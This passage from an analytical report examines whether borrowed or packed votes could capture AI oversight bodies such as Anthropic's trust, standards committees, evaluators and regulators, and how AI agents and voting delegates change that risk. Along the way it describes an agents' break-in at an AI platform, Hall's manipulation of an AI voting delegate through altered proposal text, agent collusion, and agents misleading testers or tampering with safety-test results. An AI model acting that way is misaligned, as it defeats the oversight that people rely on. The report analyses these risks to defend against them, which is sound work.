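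The case for special shares in AI oversight is strongest if their holders care about safety and know how to judge it. Mowshowitz doubts the second condition. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left, but he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A well-run Trust might appoint excellent directors who know too little about AI to recognise a dangerous model. An investor vote would not obviously fix this, since most shareholders know less about AI safety than the trustees and have more to gain from a quick release.

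Giving investors more power would also make it possible again to gain influence with borrowed shares. If a simple majority of Class A shares could dismiss the Trust, the trustees would be accountable, but a borrower could take advantage of the low turnout and cheap share loans seen at other companies to remove them. A high threshold, or a rule that counts only long-held shares, would reduce that risk. The Trust's 2023 design already had a similar rule for a different purpose, letting shareholders go to court to enforce the Trust's terms only if they had held enough of the company for long enough.

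Concentrated control also means that anyone who wants influence has fewer people to persuade or pressure. An outsider who hoped to change Anthropic's board in late 2026 would have faced four trustees and seven founders. Pressure on such a small group can succeed without any change in the votes. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

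## Could standards bodies, evaluators or regulators be captured this way?

AI developers also answer to outside bodies, such as the committees that write technical standards, the evaluators that test models and the government agencies that enforce the law. Whether borrowed votes could capture one of these bodies depends on how it assigns decision-making power. A membership association gives votes to whoever joins, a company to its shareholders and a DAO to its token holders, while a government agency leaves decisions to appointed officials.

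Membership associations have the most worrying history. Joining may require only a fee and a day's attendance, and a member who cares about only one vote can leave right after it. Flash loans are less of a concern here, because none of the main AI standards bodies, evaluators or agencies appears to allocate votes by token holdings.

### How steel companies outvoted plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes a code for safe electrical wiring. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and insurers, inspectors and electricians rely on it too. In 1980 the code let builders run wires through steel tubes, or conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install but might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The company asked the association to approve plastic as well.

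One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members who attended the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, arranged with other steel companies and their sales agents to pack that meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance, or about $435 a vote. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

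If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. Five fewer recruits would have changed the result. As at Beanstalk, the newcomers added their votes to the existing ones, so the steel companies did not need any current member to lend a vote or change sides.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to act because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against a competitor. The jury accepted that Allied Tube had broken no rule and had acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe, but still found that it had subverted the process. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

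The trial judge threw out the verdict. American companies may lobby the government without risking an antitrust claim, and the judge thought this immunity covered a vote on a code that many governments adopt. An appeals court disagreed, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the US Supreme Court also sided with Indian Head, by seven votes to two.

The Court reasoned that the association was a private body with no official authority, and that some of its members had a financial reason to keep a competitor out. The association did not become a legislature just because legislatures adopted its code. Allied Tube also could not rely on its "literal compliance with the Association's rules" as a defense. Private standards are good for competition only if safeguards stop members with a commercial interest from biasing them, and an association cannot make its members' conduct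 lawful by adopting rules that lack those safeguards.

The *Crown EMAK* test of matching votes to economic interest would not have helped at the fire association, because membership there carries no financial stake. The recruits were voting on behalf of companies whose outside gain (*G* in the earlier algebra) was large and conflicted with the association's interests.

Allied Tube's liability came to more than a hundred times what the steel companies had spent on recruits, which should deter anyone who expects to get caught. But the Supreme Court didn't rule until eight years after the meeting, and its ruling covered only the harm the standard caused through its own influence on the market, not the harm caused when governments wrote the code into law. Two weeks later the Court sent another case, *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1988), back to a lower court to reconsider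 in light of *Allied Tube*.

Antitrust law would be a weaker remedy for a captured AI safety standard. Indian Head could sue because the vote had shut its product out of the market. If AI developers packed a meeting to make a safety test easier, every developer might benefit, and the people put at risk by the easier test would struggle to bring the same kind of claim.

As a simpler remedy, the fire association now lets people vote at these meetings only if they have been members for at least 180 days, which keeps out anyone who joins at the last minute for a single vote.

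### Sweden's vote on Microsoft's file format

Something similar happened in 2007, when Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format used by its Office programs, as a standard. ISO already had a standard for office documents, which Microsoft's rivals IBM and Sun supported. Each country's standards body votes at ISO, so the Swedish Standards Institute asked a working group of companies and other organisations to choose Sweden's position.

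The group grew from 9 voting members to 34 in the two weeks before the meeting, according to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). Most or all of the newcomers were Microsoft partners, companies that sell or support its software. One opponent told The Local, in *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007), that many had signed up at the start of the meeting. They had taken no part in the earlier discussions, but could vote as soon as they paid the fee. The vote was 25 in favour and 6 against, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). By McNevin's figures, none of the nine original members voted yes.

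Microsoft blamed a single employee. According to its account in *Open XML*, the employee asked two partners by e-mail to take part, told them they would have to pay the membership fee, and mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours, and Microsoft's Swedish managers reported it to the institute. Microsoft said the e-mail had not affected the vote. An e-mail to two companies doesn't explain why more than twenty joined, though some may have had their own commercial reasons to help Microsoft.

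The institute said it annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, when the rules allowed one vote each. Techrights' *This Just in* (2007), a post on a site that campaigned against Microsoft, reproduces this explanation. Without that breach, the institute would have had no stated reason to cancel a result that the late arrivals had decided. It had no time for another vote before the international ballot closed on 2 September, so Sweden abstained.

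OOXML lost that ballot (Edge, 2007, *OOXML loses a battle*). Approval required two-thirds of the votes from ISO's full participants, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. OOXML won 17 of 32 votes from the full participants, or 53 per cent, and 18 of the 69 countries that took a side voted no, or 26 per cent. A Swedish yes would have raised the first figure to 54.5 per cent and lowered the second to 25.7 per cent, so the format would still have failed both tests.

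This second layer of voting gave some protection. Somebody who captures one country's committee gains only one vote in an international ballot and must capture other committees to gain more. To reach two-thirds of 32 votes, OOXML's supporters needed five more countries to change sides. The protection may be weak, though. Edge also noted that eleven countries had changed their class of membership at the last minute, and class determined how much a vote counted. Several countries switched to yes in a further ballot, as ABC News described in *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*, and OOXML became an ISO standard in 2008. The switched votes don't prove that anyone packed more committees, since the countries had also had months to discuss amendments to the format.

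### Who votes on AI standards

The main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its votes also go to countries, one for each participating country, whatever its size. A draft international standard must pass the same two tests that OOXML faced. OpenAI and Google cannot vote there, but their employees can join national committees and help write the drafts.

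Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee called JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. These standards matter more than most because, once the European Commission has accepted one, EU law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the Act. National standards bodies again cast the formal votes, and larger countries' votes carry more weight.

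Companies have more direct power at ETSI, a third European organisation, which grew out of the telecoms industry. They are members in their own right, and those that pay larger contributions get more votes. In 2022 the EU changed the law so that only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The change was aimed at the influence of large foreign companies, but it would also hinder attempts to sway those decisions through brief memberships.

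So an outsider who wants to capture an AI standard with temporary members has to go through the national committees, which set their own rules. A committee is vulnerable if new members can vote immediately, each member has an equal vote and few members usually turn up. The Swedish group met all three conditions in 2007. It had only nine members to make a decision with large commercial consequences, and ten friendly companies could have outvoted them all.

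The slow pace of standards work offers some protection against borrowed votes. A committee takes years to draft a standard, and most of the content comes from experts who negotiate the wording until nobody sustains an objection. A newcomer who arrives for the final ballot can accept or reject the text but can't easily rewrite it. Borrowed control is therefore better suited to blocking a strict standard than to writing a weak one, just as borrowed shares blocked the Henderson Investment buyout. A company that wants to shape the text will do better to pay an employee to sit on the committee for three years. Holding periods wouldn't stop this, because the company is already making a lasting commitment.

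### Who owns the evaluators

Evaluators test a developer's models or check its safeguards. Most of the important ones are nonprofits or private companies, so they have no publicly traded shares to borrow.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators that were already working with the company: METR, which tests the most advanced models; SecureBio, which studies biological risks; and Accenture, a consulting company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR as well as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

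METR, SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits, so, like the OpenAI Foundation, they have no shares to lend. A nonprofit may have voting members, and if anyone can join, it has the same weakness as the fire association. But many nonprofits have no voting members, and their directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

Goodfire is a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Anthropic is one of its investors. Goodfire's shares don't trade on an exchange, and investors in young companies usually need permission to transfer theirs, so a stranger could not borrow a large block for five days. Someone could still buy the whole company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*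 that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A few months later, Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors.

If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have owned one of the organisations that now inspect its models. That would have been a serious conflict of interest, but not borrowed control. A purchase on that scale is impossible to hide, so customers and regulators could discount Goodfire's later reports on OpenAI. They might not learn of control gained through a five-day loan.

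Accenture is the only publicly traded evaluator in these two groups. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) lists Booz Allen, a publicly traded defence contractor, among the companies evaluating AI systems for clients. In principle, an investor could borrow shares in either company and help elect its directors.

Borrowing votes in Accenture would be a strange way to influence a safety evaluation, because the company employs hundreds of thousands of people and its directors don't decide how one team tests one customer's model. A borrower would have to win several board seats, persuade the new board to interfere with a particular contract and hope that no one on the team complained. Even then, Anthropic could hire another evaluator. The plan meets the first condition for success, transferable votes, but would probably fail the fourth and fifth, because the vote would decide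 little and others could undo the damage.

A small evaluator that went public would be much more exposed, because its low value would make its votes cheap to borrow, while the models it can hold up may be worth billions. Suppose an evaluation company is worth $500 million and a borrower needs 6 per cent of its shares, worth $30 million, to win a close vote. At the rates in the earlier invented case, borrowing those shares for five days would cost about $2,000 in lending fees and $8,000 for the collateral. A developer with a model waiting for approval could gain far more than that by releasing it a day earlier.

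The loan might not be available, since investors often offer few shares of small companies for lending, and the legal risk would remain. Still, a company that checks products much more valuable than itself shouldn't assume its share price makes an attack too expensive. Ownership caps, which some exchanges and audit firms already have, are one possible protection.

### What the White House accord requires

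Demand for evaluators rose sharply on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord has four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

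The accord is voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord between the companies and the White House also has no rules on who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but anyone can check this criticism against the two-page accord.

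Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. A ban on holding equity prevents evaluators from profiting when the developer does well. To guard against borrowed control, an evaluator would also have to disclose who owns or votes its own shares, including on the record date for any important decision.

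The accord might also lead to a new membership body, because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings ever make decisions by vote, the rules on joining will matter a great deal, because three new members who side with the minority could turn a 4–2 defeat into a 5–4 victory. *Allied Tube* would apply more directly to this group than to most, since its founding members all compete or do business with one another.

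### Why agencies have no votes to borrow

A government agency gets its powers from a law, and a president, minister or legislature chooses the people who use them. Those officials can't temporarily transfer their jobs to someone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Neither has shareholders or paying members who elect its leaders.

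Some agencies do decide by vote. The SEC has up to five commissioners and needs a majority to adopt a rule. But each vote belongs to a named person appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A commissioner who took money to vote as an outsider directed would be taking a bribe. The same is true of the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines with the AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are also government officials.

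Private regulators are a partial exception. FINRA, for instance, lets the brokers it regulates elect some of its governors. If Congress created a similar body for AI, someone might set up small AI companies just to vote in its elections. FINRA limits this danger by reserving seats for firms of different sizes and giving many other seats to people from outside the industry.

Outsiders can still influence agencies and evaluators without borrowing any votes. A president can appoint a regulator who dislikes regulation, and that person may stay for years. A developer can also use a contract to control what an evaluator publishes. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other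 developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

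Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies. But Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. People in the field argue that their field has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are among the best qualified to test those companies' models.

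These influences may well be more common and more damaging than borrowed votes. They need different remedies because they work through people who stay in their posts and keep their own judgement. A rule that members must wait 180 days before voting would not affect a redaction clause or a friendly appointment.

| Body | Who holds the right to decide | Exposure to borrowed control |
|---|---|---|
| Association whose new members vote at once, such as Sweden's OOXML group in 2007 | Members, one vote each | High |
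| National AI standards committee | Usually member organisations | Depends on how soon newcomers can vote |
| SC 42 | Participating countries, one vote each | Low, since an outsider must capture several national committees |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Low, for the same reason |
| Small evaluator with traded shares (hypothetical) | Shareholders | High if turnout is low and shares are available to borrow |
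| Accenture and Booz Allen | Shareholders | Low, because their boards are remote from any one evaluation |
| Goodfire | Private shareholders | Very low, though a buyer could acquire the company |
| Nonprofit evaluator with a self-appointing board | Directors | None through a share loan |
| Government agency or task force | Appointed officials | None |
| Oversight body run by tokens (hypothetical for AI) | Token holders | High unless it counts votes from an earlier date and delays its decisions |

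## How do AI agents change the risk?

As far as anyone knows, people planned all the recorded cases of borrowed or packed votes. AI agents could change the risk in three ways. A person could use agents as tools to borrow votes, an agent could cast votes that their owner authorized it to cast, or an agent could gather votes for an aim that nobody gave it.

| Case | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
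| A person uses agents to borrow votes | Agents can trade in some brokerage accounts and from blockchain wallets, but no public case shows one borrowing votes |
| An agent votes under authority it received | JPMorgan uses an AI system in its shareholder voting, and some DAO members use AI delegates |
| An agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | An autonomous system has broken into an AI platform, but no public case shows one capturing an institution's votes |

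### Agents with brokerage accounts

Inskip (2026) tested 14 brokers for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* and found seven that let customers connect an AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a live account. All seven launched the service in 2026. At Robinhood, which opened to agents in May, the customer opens and funds a separate account for the agent to trade in (Robinhood, 2026). The customer bears all the risk, and Robinhood does not supervise the agent. The shares and their votes belong to the customer, so the agent needs no legal standing of its own.

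These accounts are poorly suited to borrowing votes. In October, Interactive Brokers began letting agents trade without approval for each order, but only with cash that the customer has set aside. It bars them from trading on credit and from short selling, and the customer must first approve at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. One connection that Webull offers has a default limit of $10,000 per order. At that limit, an agent would need 30,000 orders to buy the $300 million of shares in the earlier hypothetical case. An agent could still buy a few shares before a record date and sell them afterwards, but only with its customer's money.

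A hedge fund or an AI developer wouldn't need any of these services. It already has accounts, credit and lawyers, so its agents could do the research while its staff signed the share loan. The agents would help it find better targets, but the loan would cost the same and fall under the same laws.

### Can software own a share?

Software is not a legal person, so it can't own shares in its own name or sign a contract with a broker, but a company can do both. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company with no human members.

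Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that a program could control a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose members set its rules in an operating agreement. The agreement could bind the company to follow the program's decisions, and the only member could then resign. The company could still own property, sue and be sued, and hold shares in a corporation.

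The resignation is the disputed step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) replies in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York's default is 180 days, and its statute expressly allows the agreement to set a different period. Even the 90-day rule might not prevent the use of borrowed votes, because a company without members would usually have time to borrow shares, vote and return them before it had to dissolve.

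The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer argued that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, even if the literal wording allowed it, because that would defeat the purpose and structure of the law. Bayern answers that a court would first need somebody with a reason to sue. If a woman sold her house to an LLC and later learned that a robot ran the company, she would have her money and no obvious complaint.

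Bayern also thinks courts would struggle to tell a company run entirely by software from one run almost entirely by software. A single cooperative human could stay on as the only member and never interfere. An agent that can find one such person doesn't need a company without members, which makes the dispute over those companies less important than it first appears. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had moved in Bayern's direction anyway by changing their business laws to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code.

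Another critic, the law professor Lynn LoPucki, accepts that software can lawfully control a company and finds this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warns that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have a human in charge. LoPucki doubts that any one government could fix this, because companies can easily move to a place with looser rules.

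Membership bodies may be less careful than brokers and share lenders, which can refuse a company whose owners they can't identify. If governments can't tell who controls a company, a committee secretary probably can't either. One program that controlled ten companies could have outvoted the original members of the Swedish group that considered Microsoft's file format. The companies would still have needed people to represent them at the meeting, and unknown firms arriving together might have drawn attention, as the Microsoft partners did.

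### Wallets that need no owner

On a blockchain, an agent can hold votes without a company or a broker. Each account has a private key, a secret number that authorises its transactions. Whoever has the key controls the tokens, much as whoever holds cash can spend it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* contrasts this with ordinary online permissions, which the issuer can limit or withdraw. In *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern explored how digital currency might produce "independently wealthy software".

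It is less clear who would legally own the tokens. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that property law has relied on tracing things to an owner and has rules for reassigning what nobody can trace. An AI system that copies itself and earns its own money complicates those rules. But a DAO's software counts votes without checking who legally owns the tokens, so the result of a vote might take effect long before a court rules on ownership.

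A wallet can have spending limits and permissions that expire, which would restrict the agent using it. The technical standards for this are immature. *Toward Web 4.0* counted 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents, only two of which were final. It also cites an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That figure is what investors thought the projects were worth, so it doesn't show how much the agents could spend on votes.

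Blockchain votes and company votes are also starting to overlap. Dinari issues tokens that represent American shares, and Asset Servicing Times' *Dinari integrates Broadridge’s proxy voting services into dShares* reports that token holders' votes count alongside those of ordinary shareholders. An agent that held such tokens might be able to vote in a company election from a crypto wallet, provided it got past any checks on who may buy them.

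### Votes that owners hand over

Agents may not need to acquire shares or tokens, because many owners want someone else to vote on their behalf. Large investors have long paid proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at thousands of company meetings. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* reports that two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the market, and cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation can move a result by 20 percentage points.

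JPMorgan's asset management business planned to stop using proxy advisers for its American votes in 2026. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes the replacement, Proxy IQ, as an internal AI platform that collects and analyses data from 3,000 annual meetings. By that description, people may still make the final decisions. But the bank manages about $7 trillion for its clients, so even a system that only advises could influence many votes. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that JPMorgan, which had criticised the proxy advisers' power, might be becoming a new gatekeeper.

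Small shareholders may soon delegate more of their votes too. In September 2026 SEC staff cleared plans by Goldman Sachs and Tesla to let these shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, and said any company could copy Tesla's version. Guidance issued in October allows programmes, with some conditions, to follow a third party's recommendations instead (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). That third party could presumably be an AI adviser. Companies made little use of such programmes in the 2026 voting season.

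Hunter reports that individual investors vote at a rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for institutions. If individuals own 30 per cent of a company, as they do at Goldman, and vote at that rate, their unused votes amount to 21 per cent of the company's total. An adviser would need to attract less than a third of those unused votes to direct 6 per cent of the total. The borrower in the earlier hypothetical case needed $306 million in collateral to get the same percentage.

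DAO members can delegate even more simply. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that a token holder can assign votes to another blockchain address, which somebody else may control. A program could also control that address. Free Systems reports that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for DAOs, and the members of Event Horizon already have them.

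Delegation may therefore matter more than borrowing. An AI agent that shareholders authorize to vote for them doesn't have to pay for the votes or soon return them, as a borrower does, and it keeps them until the shareholders object. No shares change hands, so there is no loan to notice. The agent, or the company that built it, may also have no economic interest in the result.

Delegation is safer than a loan in principle, because owners can usually take their votes back or overrule the delegate, but in practice they may not bother. In the SEC speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, given around the start of 2026, the head of the agency's investment management division remarked on how much effort it takes to override a default. He was talking about professional fund managers who follow proxy advisers, and small investors have even less reason to check. He still welcomed AI agents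 as a nearly free way to produce voting recommendations, as long as people review the output.

AI delegates could also make borrowing harder, but the danger depends on how many separate judgements their votes reflect. Suppose AI delegates vote half of the 40 million idle shares in the invented case. If they reflect their owners' differing views and split in the same proportions as the other votes, the opponents' lead grows from 6 million votes to 8 million, and a borrower needs more shares to overcome it. But if all 20 million votes follow one system that favours the proposal, it passes by 47 million to 33 million without any borrowing.

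The maker of an AI delegate may also have a stake in the vote. AI Frontiers warns that such a delegate could be biased towards its maker's views. Some of the most popular AI systems come from companies whose boards matter for AI oversight. A shareholder might ask Claude how to vote on Anthropic's directors, or ask Google's Gemini about Alphabet's. The advice could be fair, but the shareholder would have trouble checking whether it was.

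### Andrew Hall's test of a delegate

An AI delegate may also fail to represent the person who appointed it. Andrew Hall, the political scientist behind Free Systems, gave an AI model his views on how companies should be run, then asked it how to vote on a politically charged shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own. When Hall altered the text of the proposal to mislead the model, it recommended voting yes.

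Hall built a second system to imitate ISS and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With suitable instructions, it agreed with ISS more than 90 per cent of the time, though small changes in the instructions noticeably shifted its answers. It was harder to mislead than the first system, but Hall still reversed its recommendation on a proposal at Disney.

Hall's informal tests, which he ran alone, show that an outsider might influence delegated votes without buying, borrowing or renting any. They don't show how easily anyone could mislead JPMorgan's system. Hall accepted that some of his alterations would look out of place in a real proposal, and he noted that newer models often detect such tricks. He imagines three AI systems controlling 80 per cent of proxy votes, so that a campaigner would study those models instead of persuading millions of shareholders.

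Hall mainly advises treating an AI system as one adviser among several and not letting it vote alone. He also wants delegates to ignore claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what the proposal would do. An AI company could help by warning users when a small change in wording reverses the system's answer.

### Constant watch and speed

An agent may most help someone who still wants to borrow votes by waiting for a close one. It could follow thousands of institutions, compare their past turnout and pick out the votes most likely to be close, though it can't do much about the lending fee or the legal risk. If this raised the chance of changing the result from 2.3 per cent to 10 per cent, the gain needed to justify an attempt in the earlier calculation would fall from $26 million to about $6 million.

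Proxy IQ's coverage of 3,000 meetings suggests that tracking ballots at this scale is already practical. But AI agents can't find a record date by reading documents if the company hasn't announced it yet.

Monitoring by AI agents could have a larger effect on small institutions. Few people would spend weeks studying neglected DAOs in the hope of finding one whose votes cost $600, as BarnBridge's did, but an agent could check them all every day. A small standards committee or evaluator might be similarly obscure and still make a decision worth millions to an AI developer.

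Speed helps less, because voting rules determine when votes count. A company's shareholders have to wait for the record date and then for the meeting, however fast their software is. In a DAO that counts votes instantly, an ordinary program can already borrow votes with a flash loan, so an AI agent would add little.

Defenders would also benefit from agents that watch closely and act quickly. At Indexed Finance, for example, an agent could have noticed the first attacker selling tokens and cancelled the hostile proposal within minutes.

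### Many small holdings

An agent can manage dozens of accounts as easily as one, so many small holdings might escape the 5 per cent disclosure rule. If twenty agents each held 0.3 per cent of a company's votes, they would have 6 per cent together, but each would be far below the threshold.

If one person controls all twenty, that person has to report the stake, because American law bases this duty on who has the power to vote or sell the shares. Spreading the shares across accounts makes the stake harder to see, but hiding it is still illegal.

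The answer is less certain if the agents belong to twenty different people. The law adds together the holdings of investors who act as a group, which many countries call acting in concert. A group normally requires some agreement or common plan, which needn't be in writing. A court can infer one from circumstances such as messages and the timing of trades. But agents are not legal persons, so they can't form a group themselves. If they arranged a joint vote without their owners' knowledge, a court would have to decide whether to treat the agents' messages as their owners' acts. It might, since the law generally treats a program as an instrument of the person using it.

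Agents could also vote alike without communicating, perhaps because all twenty run on the same model and read the same documents. Reaching the same conclusion separately is not normally an agreement. But *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* lists collusion among agents as a threat, so a regulator couldn't safely assume that agents had acted independently just because no agreement could be proved.

The closest existing dispute concerns human investors who follow the same proxy adviser. An executive order by President Trump told the SEC to consider when this makes them a group. In the same speech, the SEC official mentioned "real concern" that habitually following an adviser's recommendations could make investors a group. A broad rule might turn thousands of people who use the same AI voting app into a group without their knowledge. Under a narrow rule, one model could direct far more than 5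 per cent of a company's votes without any of its users having to report.

Good records would make hidden agreements easier to prove. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what it did. FINRA advises brokers to track agents' actions and work out where human oversight is needed, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. An investigator with those logs might learn more about the agents' plans than anyone learned about the hedge funds in Hong Kong. The logs would be less useful if the agents had communicated through channels they didn't cover.

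### Reasons for doubt

An agent acting for itself would find it very hard to borrow shares. It has no credit history and probably no money for collateral, and brokers and lenders want to know who their clients are. The new agent accounts all depend on a human customer, and Inskip included only brokers that stop agents from withdrawing or transferring money. A company run by software might satisfy Bayern's reading of the law but still fail to persuade a bank to open an account.

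An agent can avoid most of these obstacles by using a blockchain wallet, but blockchain votes rarely concern AI oversight. An agent that captured a neglected DAO could steal money, which might help it pay for something else, but it would not gain power over a safety test.

Someone who wants to weaken AI oversight also has easier options. An AI developer can negotiate what an evaluator may publish, hire the evaluator's staff or lobby its own regulators. To avoid a safety test, an agent might try to mislead the testers or tamper with the results. Either would be quicker than electing directors who might persuade a company to change the test months later.

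These doubts apply most to an agent with its own aims. They apply much less to a rich company that uses agents to choose its targets, because the company already has the money, accounts and lawyers. They hardly apply to an AI delegate, which needs no capital and has its users' permission to vote.

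## Can holding periods and vote escrow keep borrowed votes out?

Borrowed votes are cheap partly because the borrower needs them for only a few days. Holding periods and vote escrow both lengthen that time. A holding period means that a vote counts only if the voter has owned the share, token or membership for a set time beforehand. Vote escrow prevents the voter from selling or returning it until a lock ends, which may be long after the vote. Both defences raise the borrower's costs by tying up money for longer, so they protect an expensive company much better than a small committee with cheap memberships.

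### The record-date dilemma

An ordinary record date gives votes to whoever owns shares on a single day, and every choice of day has a drawback. If it falls long before the meeting, people can sell their shares and still vote. In the 2015 contest at DuPont, the record date was 17 March and the meeting 13 May, so someone who sold on 18 March could still vote eight weeks later. Fos and Holderness report that trading on the record date was more than four times as heavy as in late February. They think such surges may come partly from people who want votes for a private benefit.

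AmTrust, the insurer whose shares Carl Icahn bought too late to vote, postponed its meeting but kept the original record date of 5 April. Icahn therefore still had no votes, even though shareholders who had sold since that date kept theirs. Fos and Holderness suspect that AmTrust's managers preferred the old list of voters, or hoped that people who had sold would lose interest.

A late record date reduces this problem, but if the company announces it in advance, borrowers know when to borrow. An early announcement also helps honest investors, who can buy shares or recall those they have lent. European law requires companies to tell all investors the date at the same time and well in advance. American managers have more freedom, and Fos and Holderness found that they were more likely to announce the date early when a vote was controversial. Shareholders' own proposals passed less often when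 managers announced the date early. One possible reason is that small investors, who tend to support management, rely on these announcements, while some professionals learn the date elsewhere.

Since August 2009, Delaware has let a board set one date for deciding who receives notice of a meeting and a later date, up to the day of the meeting, for deciding who may vote. Under the Delaware Code, the board must choose the later date when it sets the first one. Otherwise, the notice date applies to both.

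In a corporation without shares, the default rule is that anyone who is a member on the day of a meeting can vote. Someone can therefore join in the morning and vote that afternoon, unless the corporation has adopted a stricter rule.

A late voting date stops people from selling first and voting afterwards, but a borrower can hold the shares on the later date. An institution could check ownership on both dates and count the smaller holding. Someone could still take out a short loan for each date unless the institution also checked in between.

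### Counting past ownership

Blockchains make such checks easy because they record every balance. Wango and colleagues compare several ways to use those records. The simplest is a snapshot taken before voting opens, which shuts out flash borrowers. But people who write their own proposals know when the snapshot will be taken. The first attacker at Indexed Finance, for example, bought tokens before submitting the hostile proposal.

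The snapshot therefore needs to come from a time before outsiders could know about the proposal. An institution could wait for a proposal and then pick a random day from the previous 90. A borrower who had held shares for only five of those days would have a 1 in 18 chance of getting any votes.

Another method is to average each person's holdings over time:

votes = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*t*ₘ

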